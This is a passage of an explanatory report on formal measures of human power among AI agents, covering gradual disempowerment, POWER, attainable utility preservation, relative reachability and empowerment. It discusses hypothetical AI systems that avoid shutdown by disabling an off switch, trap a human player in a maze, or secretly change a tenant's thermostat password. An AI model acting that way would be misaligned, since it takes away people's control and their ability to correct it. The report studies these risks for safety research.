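# Measuring Human Power in Systems of Interacting AI Agents

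## How people can lose power among AI agents, and how the situation is modelled

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that chooses and carries out actions with little supervision. It can book travel, buy supplies, write and run code, negotiate with other agents or delegate part of its work. When many agents act for many people, what each person can achieve depends on the agents' joint behaviour as well as the person's own choices. Human power here means a person's ability to bring about what they want, and disempowerment is a fall in that ability. Researchers have proposed three families of formal measures of human power. The first averages the value a person could attain under many different aims, the second measures the information capacity of the channel from a person's actions to later outcomes, and the third adds up a person's chances of attaining their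 goals. Much of the interest in these measures comes from concern that people could lose power gradually.

### Control lost in small transfers

People can gradually lose options among AI agents even when no agent breaks a rule or seeks power. In a hypothetical case, a shopkeeper's wholesaler lets an AI agent set prices, the bank puts an agent in charge of small loans, and the shopkeeper, short of time, gets an agent to deal with the other two. Each step saves someone money, and at first a phone call could reverse any of them. Some years later, the shopkeeper wants to stock different goods. By then, the wholesaler's agent quotes only for standard baskets, the bank's agent lends only against them, and the people who answer the phone at both firms no longer know how to make an exception. It would be hard to identify when the shopkeeper lost the option.

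People can delegate decisions without this kind of loss. They regularly delegate to accountants and pilots, for example, and can still change their minds. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the existential concern begins when people permanently lose the mechanisms for altering objectives, rules and authority, which a series of individually reasonable decisions can weaken.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that this could happen to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states currently serve human wants fairly well partly because people control them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. It gives more weight to implicit control. These systems need human labour and thought to run, so they cannot drift very far from what keeps people willing and able to take part.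 In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Even a harmful ideology is limited, because a community that it ruins stops spreading it.

If AI systems take over the work, both kinds of control weaken. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that don't. A state funded by AI profits comes to resemble an oil-funded "rentier" state, which depends less on its citizens and is less accountable to them. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI agents may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. A healthy system also can't be relied on to correct a failing one. For example, if the state taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income, the payments make up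 for lost wages, but citizens become dependent on the state when it no longer needs their support.

Kulveit and colleagues see this process ending with a population unable to command resources or influence outcomes. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. They write that this loss of power can occur even while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

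Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose out this way but doubts that everybody would, unless the AI systems were also misaligned, meaning that they didn't pursue the interests of the people they were supposed to serve. He argues that when wages vanish, income flows to the people who own capital, and their AI agents can invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among easily copied workers might push those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever was left. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were about to lose control, and strong reasons to coordinate. In notes he calls very rough, Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration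 of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also builds a version of the disempowerment argument that he finds more convincing than he expected, in which some twenty competing AI companies sell people assistants that flatter them and play down the long-run loss.

A co-author of the paper replied to a similar criticism in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Even if every person had a perfectly loyal AI representative, he wrote, the representatives might fail to solve collective action problems. His example is an arms race among neighbouring polities. Cleverer diplomats might end it, or they might race one another to make irrevocable commitments. He is not certain which, and says his view depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

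No evidence settles this yet, but both sides take seriously a future in which most people lose power. They differ over whether a few keep it. In that future, humanity's average power or total wealth could hold steady while most people's options shrank, so a useful measure has to start from individuals. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that reinforces the decline and leave out the resistance and open conflict it would provoke. If he is right, human power will fall in some places and recover in others, and nobody can predict its course by extending a trend line.

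A decline in human power is hard to detect. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to quantify disempowerment and suggest society-wide indicators, such as the share of output produced by AI, but they concede that many systems have no external reference point. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that, with military AI, decreases in human control may be too subtle for anyone to notice before human authority is gone, and that researchers still lack a formal framework that defines what to look for.

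### Which power

Theorists disagree about what power is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* contrasts two definitions. Power-over is getting someone else to do what you want. In the political scientist Robert Dahl's version, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Power-to is an ability or capacity to act. Some writers treat power-over as a special case of power-to, namely the capacity to impose one's will on others. Others, according to the same entry, think it is a mistake to merge the two.

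The distinction shows why "AI systems will gain power" does not imply "people will lose it". *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) examines this inference and separates three forms the loss could take. Domination means that an AI system has illegitimate power over people. (Power over people can also be legitimate, as when a good basketball coach directs the team with its consent and for its benefit.) Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build flourishing daily lives. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

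Domination by definition always has a loser, but an agent can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains wealth and with it power-to, and the patients gain power-to as well. The usual argument that goal-driven AI systems will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, is about power-to. It therefore does not show that people will lose anything. Whether they do depends on how the AI systems gain power, for instance whether they take scarce resources that people need.

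People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can lose it through disruption alone. What AI systems can do is therefore a poor guide to what people can do, and the measures in this field assess the latter directly.

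Bales mostly considers AI systems with very ambitious goals, but the central case for this report is many systems with modest goals that together incapacitate people. He acknowledges in his notes that this might happen, as locusts strip a field although each eats little, but sets it aside because modelling it would take a separate paper.

A person can have power without using it. A tenant who can veto rent increases has that power even in a year when no increase is proposed. Similarly, on one view that Bales describes, an AI system that could illegitimately control people dominates them even if it never does so. The formal measures are meant to measure the power a person has, which depends on what would happen if the person tried to use it. Inferring this from a record of what the person did requires some model of the alternatives.

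The power a person holds is also hard to infer from what they own, because money is of little use when no agent will sell. The political theorist Peter Morriss calls reducing power to resources the "vehicle fallacy", but Keith Dowding replies that it is not a fallacy if one measures the resources correctly.

### The parts of the model

Most of the measures use the same few modelling concepts. An example situation is a flat where one AI agent runs the tenant's boiler and another buys the gas.

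A state is a description of the situation at one moment, in as much detail as the model requires, such as "17 degrees indoors, gas in the tank". An action is something a player can do in a state, such as turning the thermostat dial up. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "below 18 degrees, turn the dial up nine times out of ten". A reward function assigns a number to each state, with higher numbers for states that are better for some aim. For example, it might give one point for every hour at 20 degrees or more.

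In a Markov game, several players all act at each step, and the world moves from state $s$ to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, where $a$ lists everybody's actions. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and actions, so earlier history matters only to the extent that the state includes it. In the flat, turning the dial up warms the room only if the boiler agent fires the boiler and the buying agent has bought gas.

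Once the modeller fixes the AI agents' policies, the agents become part of the tenant's surroundings. Write $a_h$ for the tenant's action, $a_R$ for the combined actions of the AI agents, and $\pi_R(a_R \mid s)$ for the probability of that combination. The tenant then faces a world with

$$P_{\pi}(s' \mid s, a_h) = \sum_{a_R} \pi_R(a_R \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_R).$$

If the boiler agent obeys the dial 80% of the time and the buying agent, independently, has gas in stock half the time, turning the dial up gives a warm room with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The dial itself works as before, but the two agents together have changed what it can achieve.

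Several of the measures are expressed in bits. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives. A choice among $k$ equally likely alternatives carries $\log_2 k$ bits, so a dial with eight equally likely settings carries 3 bits. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) also measure power in bits. A person who can choose among $k$ goals and be certain of attaining whichever one they choose has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. Their model gives humans goals instead of reward functions. A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they want, such as all the states in which the flat is at 20 degrees or more.

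### What every measure has to settle

Two analysts can agree on the game and still report opposite changes in power, because the game leaves several choices open.

Any measure of human power has to be defined for particular people. Chin and colleagues stress that control is always relative to a person or group and to a level. The same agent may therefore benefit a manager while taking away all of a clerk's discretion. It is also easy to leave out bystanders, who are affected by an agent that assists someone else.

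A measure of power also depends on which outcomes it counts. If it counts every distinguishable state, trivial variety, such as a choice among eight shades of grey, adds to a person's measured power. Counting only what the person really wants requires somebody to know what that is. Bales counts only the ingredients of a flourishing life. Heitzig and Potham include a wide range of possible goals, arguing that people's actual goals change and that an AI system cannot reliably identify them. The set of goals that a measure covers is its goal family.

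Whether an agent increases or reduces a person's power can depend on the time horizon. An agent that takes over the tenant's bookkeeping lets the tenant do more this month, but if the tenant slowly forgets how to read the accounts, the calculated effect on the tenant's power over ten years may be negative. Many models handle time with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a result $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same result now.

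Whether people have lost power also depends on the baseline, which might be their power before the agents arrived, their power in a parallel world where the agents do nothing, or somebody else's power. In relative disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues use the term, people can have more power than they did in the past but less relative to AI systems, whose share is growing.

The last choice, which may be the least visible, is how people and AI agents are assumed to behave. Some measures assume the person follows the best possible policy. Others model what a person with a given goal would actually do; Heitzig and Potham's model includes limited rationality and people's expectations about one another. The modeller also has to make assumptions about the AI agents. If the modeller extrapolates from the log of past requests, an agent that grants all the tenant's usual requests but would block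 an unusual one looks harmless.

### Four buttons

A toy example, invented for this report, lets us compare the measures. A person presses one of four buttons, labelled 1 to 4. One of four outcomes follows, and the game ends. The AI agents' policies are fixed.

| | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 | Button 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 0 | outcome 1 | outcome 2 | outcome 3 | outcome 4 |
| Case 1 | outcome 1 | outcome 2 | outcome 1 | outcome 2 |
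| Case 2 | outcome 1 | outcome 1 or 2, even odds | outcome 1 | outcome 1 or 2, even odds |
| Case 3 | outcome 2 | outcome 3 | outcome 4 | outcome 1 |

In case 0, no agent interferes and each button gives its own outcome. In case 1, an AI agent redirects button 3 to outcome 1 and button 4 to outcome 2. Case 2 keeps that agent and adds a second one, which replaces outcome 2 with outcome 1 half the time, whichever button led to it. In cases 1 and 2, it makes no difference whether the person knows about the agents, because no button works better for an available outcome than the one with the matching label.

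Case 3 starts again from case 0. A single agent rewires the panel without the person knowing, so that every button gives a different outcome from the one on its label. Each of the four outcomes still takes only one press, but someone who wants outcome 3 and trusts the labels will press button 3 and get outcome 4.

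## Power as average attainable value, for one player and for several

Average attainable value measures a person's power by how well they could do at each of many aims they might have, averaged over those aims. For example, money, friends and general knowledge would help someone become either a janitor or president, as Harris (2022) points out in *Instrumental convergence in single-agent systems*, so a person who has them has power even before deciding which to become.

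### From attainable utility to POWER

Attainable utility is the best expected reward that a player can collect from a given state when pursuing a given reward function $R$. With discounting, it is

$$V^*_R(s,\gamma)=\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],$$

where the maximum runs over all the player's policies. Take the tenant whose heating depends on two AI agents, and give one point for every warm hour, with $\gamma = 0.9$ per hour. If the flat is warm now and the tenant can keep it warm for good, the attainable utility is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. If the boiler agent is about to turn the heating off for ever, it is 1, for the present hour only.

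That is one figure for one aim. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) start from a prominent philosophical view, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and average over reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

The distribution $\mathcal D$ assigns a weight to each goal in the family. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the present state, which the player gets whatever they do (the tenant's one warm hour, in the gloomy case). The fraction in front converts the result to an average reward per step by dividing it by $\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, the total weight on rewards from the next step onwards. Without this division, the figure would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1.

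POWER takes the maximum over policies inside the average over reward functions, so the player learns the reward function first and then chooses the best policy for it. This order makes POWER a measure of flexibility. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. A player permanently stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the mean of one draw. A player who can settle in either of two states has 2/3, the mean of the higher of two draws. A player who can stay put or visit a neighbouring state, but can't remain there for two steps running, has an intermediate POWER of $(2/3+\gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$, or about 0.61 at $\gamma=0.5$.

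Turner and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a reversible change can affect POWER. If an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, the states' POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the width of the range of rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, a change that the tenant can undo in one step lowers the tenant's POWER by at most 0.01. The shopkeeper's POWER would barely have changed while a phone call could still reverse each step, and would have dropped once the people answering the phone had forgotten how to make an exception. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, POWER therefore detects permanent losses well but gives poor early warning of them, unless the analyst's model already includes the forgetting.

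POWER also depends on $\mathcal D$. If $\mathcal D$ puts all its weight on reward functions that favor being switched off, the switched-off state has the highest POWER.

### The four buttons and option value

On the panel of four buttons, the calculation takes only one step. The person learns how much each outcome is worth to them, again drawn independently and uniformly, and presses the best button. The highest of $k$ such draws averages $k/(k+1)$, which gives the answer in three of the cases. In case 2, the person can choose outcome 1, worth $x$, or an even gamble between outcomes 1 and 2, worth $(x+y)/2$. The better of the two is worth $x/2 + \max(x,y)/2$, which averages $1/4 + 1/3 = 7/12$.

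| | What the person can choose among | POWER | Excess over 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 0 | all four outcomes | 4/5 | 3/10 |
| Case 1 | outcomes 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Case 2 | outcome 1, or an even gamble between 1 and 2 | 7/12 | 1/12 |
| Case 3 | all four outcomes | 4/5 | 3/10 |

Someone with no influence averages 1/2, because a fixed outcome is a single random draw. Someone who must choose a button before learning what the outcomes are worth also averages 1/2. The last column is therefore the person's option value, which is what they gain by choosing after they learn those values instead of before. Between case 0 and case 2, POWER falls by 27% but option value falls by 72%, so an analyst who reports percentage changes in POWER should also state what POWER value corresponds to no influence.

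In case 3, rewiring the panel does not reduce the person's POWER. The best policy for someone who wants outcome 3 is to press button 2, and POWER assumes the person follows the best policy, however they found it.

POWER also depends on the goal family. Suppose outcomes 1 and 3 differ only in colour, as do outcomes 2 and 4, and nobody cares about colour. The analyst should then give each pair a single shared draw. POWER is then 2/3 in both case 0 and case 1, so the agent that removed half of the outcomes took away nothing of value.

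### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner and colleagues devised POWER to study AI systems, not people. Several writers had argued that intelligent agents would seek power whatever their goals, and others had replied that this projected human instincts onto machines. Turner and colleagues showed that the tendency can come from the structure of the environment, without any such instincts.

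A small fork shows how the proof works. The left branch leads to one resting place and the right branch to two. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three places in six ways, and the best place is on the left in two of them and on the right in four. More generally, suppose the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other. Whenever a reward function makes the smaller side best, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes the larger side best. So, among all the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many make the larger side best as make the smaller side best. This is the sense in which "most" reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

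When the player cares only about average reward over an unlimited future, the result covers many more environments. Optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set of states where the player could stay for good. Since designers often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, most reward functions favour avoiding it. Most also favour staying alive in the video game Pac-Man, even without the game's own scoring, because a living player can reach thousands of resting points other than the one final screen that follows death.

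The theorem covers optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all of which the player can observe. It requires one set of options to contain an exact copy of the other, which irregular randomness in the environment can prevent. It also counts each rearrangement of the rewards once, although a real designer is more likely to choose some reward functions than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and expect the main conclusions to generalise, but haven't proved it.

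Optimal policies do not always lead to states with high POWER. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. When reward functions are drawn uniformly, the first action is optimal for only a third of them and the second for two thirds. This can happen because POWER is a mean, so a few reward functions with very high attainable value can raise it, while the probability that an action is optimal depends on how many reward functions it is best for.

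The more important gap for human disempowerment is that the theorem covers only one player. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they write that they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking disempowers anyone else. An analyst can still use POWER as a measure without the theorem, computing it for a tenant or a shopkeeper without assuming anything about what AI systems tend to seek.

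### Penalties for closing off options

Turner had already put attainable utility to a more practical use in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which considers a factory robot whose designers have given it a faulty reward function. The designers can correct the function once they notice the fault, but by then the robot may have broken expensive equipment. *Conservative Agency* proposes attainable utility preservation, which penalises the robot for changing how well it could do at other tasks.

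Write $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ for the attainable utility under reward function $R_i$ if the agent takes action $a$ now and plays optimally afterwards, and $\varnothing$ for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The sum in the numerator is the total change in what the agent could attain, compared with doing nothing for one step. The denominator makes the penalty independent of the units of reward, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The auxiliary reward functions $R_i$ need not resemble what the designers want. In tests on small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues drew them at random, usually thirty at a time, and found that as few as five were enough to prevent side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner where it couldn't be retrieved. They attribute this to the attainable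 utilities of different aims rising and falling together, as when spilled paint interferes with every task that needs a clean floor.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage the robot from avoiding shutdown. If the designers are about to turn the robot off, it can hide and keep abilities it would otherwise lose. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

The off switch also exposes a weakness in the one-step comparison. Suppose the robot will be turned off unless it disables the switch within two steps. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it on the first seems to gain almost nothing. For an auxiliary function that gives a reward of 1 per step for staying on, with the paper's discount of 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch at once is 1. The penalty would be 250 if the comparison were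 with actual shutdown. The version that learned without a model of the environment failed this test. The remedy is to compare what happens over several steps when the agent acts once and then does nothing with what happens when it does nothing throughout.

$\lambda$ is also hard to set. In the grid worlds, an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts $\lambda$ during operation to bound the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It does this with conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that give guarantees without strong assumptions about the data. It also replaces the attainable utilities with arbitrary scoring functions.

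Relative reachability is a close relative and slightly older. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) define it in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. The reachability $\rho(x;y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ is 1 if the agent is already there, and otherwise the expected value of $\gamma$ raised to the number of steps the journey takes under the best policy. Without discounting, it is simply the best achievable chance of ever arriving. The penalty for being in state $x$ when the baseline state is $b$ is the average loss of reachability over all $N$ states:

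$$\text{penalty}(x,b)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y}\big[\rho(b;y)-\rho(x;y)\big]^{+},$$

where the plus sign means that a negative difference, which is a gain in reachability, counts as zero.

An earlier approach measured only whether the agent could return to the baseline, so it gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Averaging over all states makes the penalty larger when the agent breaks more vases.

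Much of the paper is about the choice of baseline, and its examples show how a measure of options can go wrong when other people are around. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to take the dish off the belt, because that state becomes unreachable once the customer eats the sushi. Using what would have happened had the agent never acted as the baseline removes this incentive but creates a different problem. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt then has an incentive to put it back afterwards and let it break, because the vase is broken in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, with allowance for delayed effects. In their grid-world tests, this baseline avoided both problems when combined with either relative reachability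 or attainable utility.

The two penalties belong to one family. Attainable utility preservation reduces to relative reachability if only losses count and there is one reward function per state, equal to 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise. Heitzig and Potham's individual power is a hybrid of the two. Unlike both penalties, POWER compares only averages. Suppose the person at the four buttons can choose between outcomes 1 and 2, and an agent swaps these for outcomes 3 and 4. POWER is 2/3 before and after, but the person's attainable utility rises for some aims and falls for others, with an average absolute change of 4/15.

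As originally defined, all of these measures score the AI agent's options. This is reasonable for a robot that has to remain correctable, but it can completely miss harm to people. If a boiler agent changed the thermostat's password and kept the new one secret, the tenant could no longer set the temperature. The agent's own attainable utilities would hardly change, because it could still produce any temperature and restore the old password at any time.

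The analyst can instead compute the same quantities for the tenant, treating the AI agents as part of the environment. At the four buttons, with case 0 as the baseline, the person's average loss of undiscounted reachability over the four outcomes is 1/2 in case 1 and 5/8 in case 2. The loss is zero in case 3 because reachability, like POWER, assumes the best policy.

### POWER in games

Treating the agents as part of the environment works only once their policies are given. If they react to the person and to one another, whoever measures the person's power has to choose which of the agents' possible behaviours to assume. Stavrianos and Turner (2021) propose a way to make this choice in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*.

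Their setting is a Bayesian game. Each player privately learns their own type, which determines their reward function, from a joint distribution that everybody knows. All the players then act once, at the same time. A strategy tells a player how to act for each type, possibly at random. Let $\sigma$ be the list of everybody's strategies and $\sigma_{-i}$ the same list without player $i$. Then

$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\Big],$$

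where $f_i$ is the reward that player $i$ can expect from action $a_i$, given their type $t_i$ and the others' strategies. In words, the others carry on as they are, and player $i$ makes the best of it for each possible aim. Stavrianos illustrates this with a team project. If your colleagues do whatever you ask, your POWER is as high as it can be, and if they sabotage everything you try, it is as low as it can be. Ordinary colleagues with aims of their own fall somewhere in between.

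Turner first tried defining power as what you can enforce against everyone's best efforts to stop you, but gave that up as not quite right. The two definitions differ greatly for people among AI agents. Under a worst-case measure, a boiler agent that reliably obeys would add nothing to the tenant's power, because it could have disobeyed. The definition with fixed strategies counts the agent's obedience in full, so it can't distinguish an agent that has to obey from one that merely happens to.

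The main theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards add up to the same number $c$ whatever happens. For any list of strategies,

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}(i,\sigma)\;\ge\;c,$$

with equality if and only if $\sigma$ is a Nash equilibrium, which means that each player's strategy is already a best response to the others' for every type. The proof is short. A player's best response earns at least as much as the strategy they are actually using. What the players actually earn adds up to $c$, so their best responses add up to at least $c$. The two totals are equal only when nobody could do better by changing strategy.

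In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and the other player wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0, so $c=1$. Suppose both always show heads. The matcher can keep winning by continuing to show heads, so their POWER is 1. The other player, who is losing every round, could win every round by switching to tails, so their POWER is also 1, and the sum is 2. At the equilibrium, where both choose at random with even odds, neither can expect more than 1/2, so each has a POWER of 1/2 and the sum is 1.

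The extra POWER comes from an opponent's predictability. In an intermediate case, the matcher shows heads 70% of the time while the other player randomises evenly. The matcher's POWER is 1/2, as it is at equilibrium, because it depends only on how the other player behaves. The other player's POWER is 0.7, because they could win 70% of the time by always showing tails. A player who becomes less predictable reduces their opponent's POWER without changing their own. Stavrianos and Turner suggest that POWER therefore grows scarcer as agents get smarter and make fewer mistakes that others can exploit.

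In the comments, a reader called adamShimi said the result seemed obvious, because if you play better in a game that not everyone can win, the others have less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he had not believed the theorem at first. He had expected the sum to always equal $c$, which is false away from equilibrium. He also valued having a proof of an idea that had previously only seemed plausible, using the same notion of power as in the single-player results. AdamShimi was somewhat more impressed after this, but pointed out that the definition requires you to know what the other players will actually do, a problem that matters more for anyone who wants to measure power in practice.

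Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, disliked the implication that total POWER rises as everyone plays worse. He suggested giving each player a share of a fixed total instead. Turner objected that this would force a constant sum onto a quantity that doesn't have one. Both have a point, but the matching pennies example suggests that the sum isn't an amount of power the players hold between them. When both always show heads, either could win, but not both, so the sum counts the same prize twice. People's own figures are a better measure than the sum of whether they are losing power to AI agents.

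Even those figures can overstate what a player could actually achieve. Stavrianos and Turner mention a chess game between two beginners, either of whom would win easily with optimal play. If a near-perfect program replaces one beginner, the other's POWER falls, but no lower than what perfect play could secure against that program. If perfect play could secure a draw, the beginner has the POWER of someone who can draw, although no beginner would ever manage it.

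The definition also leaves out part of what people mean by bargaining power. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who convincingly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, and so benefits from having fewer options. Turner accepts that this is a kind of power but treats it as outside the scope of the work.

At the opposite extreme are common-payoff games, in which all players have identical rewards. Stavrianos and Turner suspect, without a proof, that the sum of POWER in these games equals the sum of each player's best-case POWER, but this can't be true at every equilibrium. Suppose a clerk and an AI agent each receive 2 if they both file documents under system A, 1 if they both use system B, and 0 if they use different systems. Both using B is an equilibrium, since switching alone gives 0. The clerk's POWER there is 1, half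 of what it would be if the agent used A. The conjecture does hold when the two have settled on the best joint plan. An AI agent that wants exactly what a person wants can therefore leave that person with less power than they could have had, because the two are stuck in a bad convention. Such a convention would presumably be harder to escape with many agents, each adjusted to the habits of the rest.

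Between the two extremes, Stavrianos and Turner conjecture that one player's gain in POWER tends to be another's loss, depending on how similar their rewards are. They have proved only the constant-sum case. In a warning above the copy of Stavrianos's post on his website, Turner also calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an AI system's goals, because rewards in training shape what a system learns without necessarily becoming what it pursues. This weakens predictions about AI behaviour that rest on reward functions, but it matters less when the reward functions only describe aims that a person might have.

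### A human and an AI in a maze

The following year, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo of Gladstone AI tried to measure the conflict between a human and an AI player directly, and they reported the main results in *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022). Both players are simple optimisers that move around a grid, not people or modern AI agents, so the experiments are best read as an early test of the measure.

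Harris and Suo first sampled many reward functions for the human player and computed the best policy for each, while the AI player moved at random. This stage represented people learning to live in a world without capable AI. They then froze the human's policies, sampled reward functions for the AI player, and computed its best policy against each frozen human policy. This assumes that AI systems learn so much faster than people that human policies can be treated as fixed. Finally, they computed both players' POWER at every joint state (every pair of positions) by averaging over the sampled pairs of reward functions.

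The correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's POWER across all the joint states shows whether the players' interests clashed. At +1, the states that are good for one player are equally good for the other. A negative correlation means that states which give one player a lot of POWER tend to give the other little. When the two players always had the same rewards, the correlation was exactly +1. The interesting case is when their rewards were statistically independent, so neither had any reason to help or harm the other.

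In a 31-cell maze, the correlation was negative every time. Harris and Suo also tested a rule that barred the players from sharing a cell, which let one block the other.

| | Players can pass through each other | Players can block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted players ($\gamma=0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted players ($\gamma=0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking made the conflict milder for short-sighted players and worse for far-sighted ones. Short-sighted players both lost POWER when they stood next to each other, so they shared an interest in keeping apart. For far-sighted players, the AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human's POWER was low in those states. The option to trap the human appeared quite abruptly as Harris and Suo raised the discount factor above about 0.9, which surprised them.

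Harris and Suo use the term "instrumental misalignment-by-default" for the general pattern in which players with unrelated goals end up disagreeing about which states are valuable. The corridor is a convincing example because the AI player gains from the human's confinement. The results without blocking should be read more cautiously. Harris and Suo draw a separate reward for every pair of positions, so the human faces a new set of rewards whenever the AI player moves, which they describe as an indirect interaction.

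That choice alone can change the human's POWER, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a short-sighted human chooses between two cells. If the AI player can only stand still, each cell has one known reward, and the better cell is worth 2/3 on average. If the AI player might move to either of two positions and the human can't tell which, each cell is worth the average of two draws, and the better cell is worth 37/60 on average, or about 0.62. The human loses POWER because the AI player has more options, even though the AI player wants nothing the human has. This loss comes from unpredictability. People can really lose power among AI agents this way, but the remedy would differ from the remedy for competition over resources.

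Harris and Suo describe their findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic study. They note that real rewards are sparser than uniform draws and often follow power laws. They think misalignment by default is fairly robust, but say it would be good news if they were wrong. In discussion, Harris agreed that the model suits the limit in which AI systems learn vastly faster than people, and does not describe the transition towards it.

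The human's "POWER" figure has a further limit. The human player learned in a world where the AI moved at random, and it never adapts to the trained AI. The figure is therefore the average value the human gets by playing its old policy against the trained AI, which can be much lower than the value it could attain. The rewired panel of case 3 shows the size of the gap. Someone who learned the buttons before the rewiring, and still trusts the labels, presses the button for their favourite outcome and always gets one of the other three. That outcome is worth 2/5 on average, less than the 1/2 they would get with no influence at all. By Turner and colleagues' definition, the same person at the same panel has a POWER of 4/5.

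## Empowerment as the capacity of the channel from actions to outcomes

Empowerment, unlike POWER, can be computed without choosing a distribution over aims. It treats a person's surroundings as a communication channel, with the person's actions as input and later states as output, and it equals the channel's capacity, which is the most information that could pass through it. If the temperature of a tenant's room follows every turn of the thermostat dial, the channel from dial to temperature has a high capacity, which would fall to zero if the dial were disconnected.

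### From mutual information to capacity

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. If a quantity $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, and a two-headed coin has none. The mutual information between an action $A$ and a later state $S'$ is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state:

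$$I(A;S')=H(S')-H(S'\mid A),$$

where $H(S'\mid A)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The relation is symmetric, so the state carries equally much information about the action.

Suppose the tenant tosses a fair coin each evening to decide whether to turn the dial up or down, and a neighbour later looks only at the thermometer. If the room always follows the dial, the neighbour learns 1 bit about the dial. If the room does the opposite one time in ten, the neighbour learns 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the dial is disconnected, the neighbour learns nothing about it.

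Mutual information also depends on the tenant's habits. If the tenant turns the dial up every evening, the neighbour gets 0 bits, however well the heating works, because the neighbour already knew the room would be warm. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any distribution over actions could produce, so it doesn't depend on the tenant's habits.

### What the definition counts

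Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of $n$ actions to the state at the end of it:

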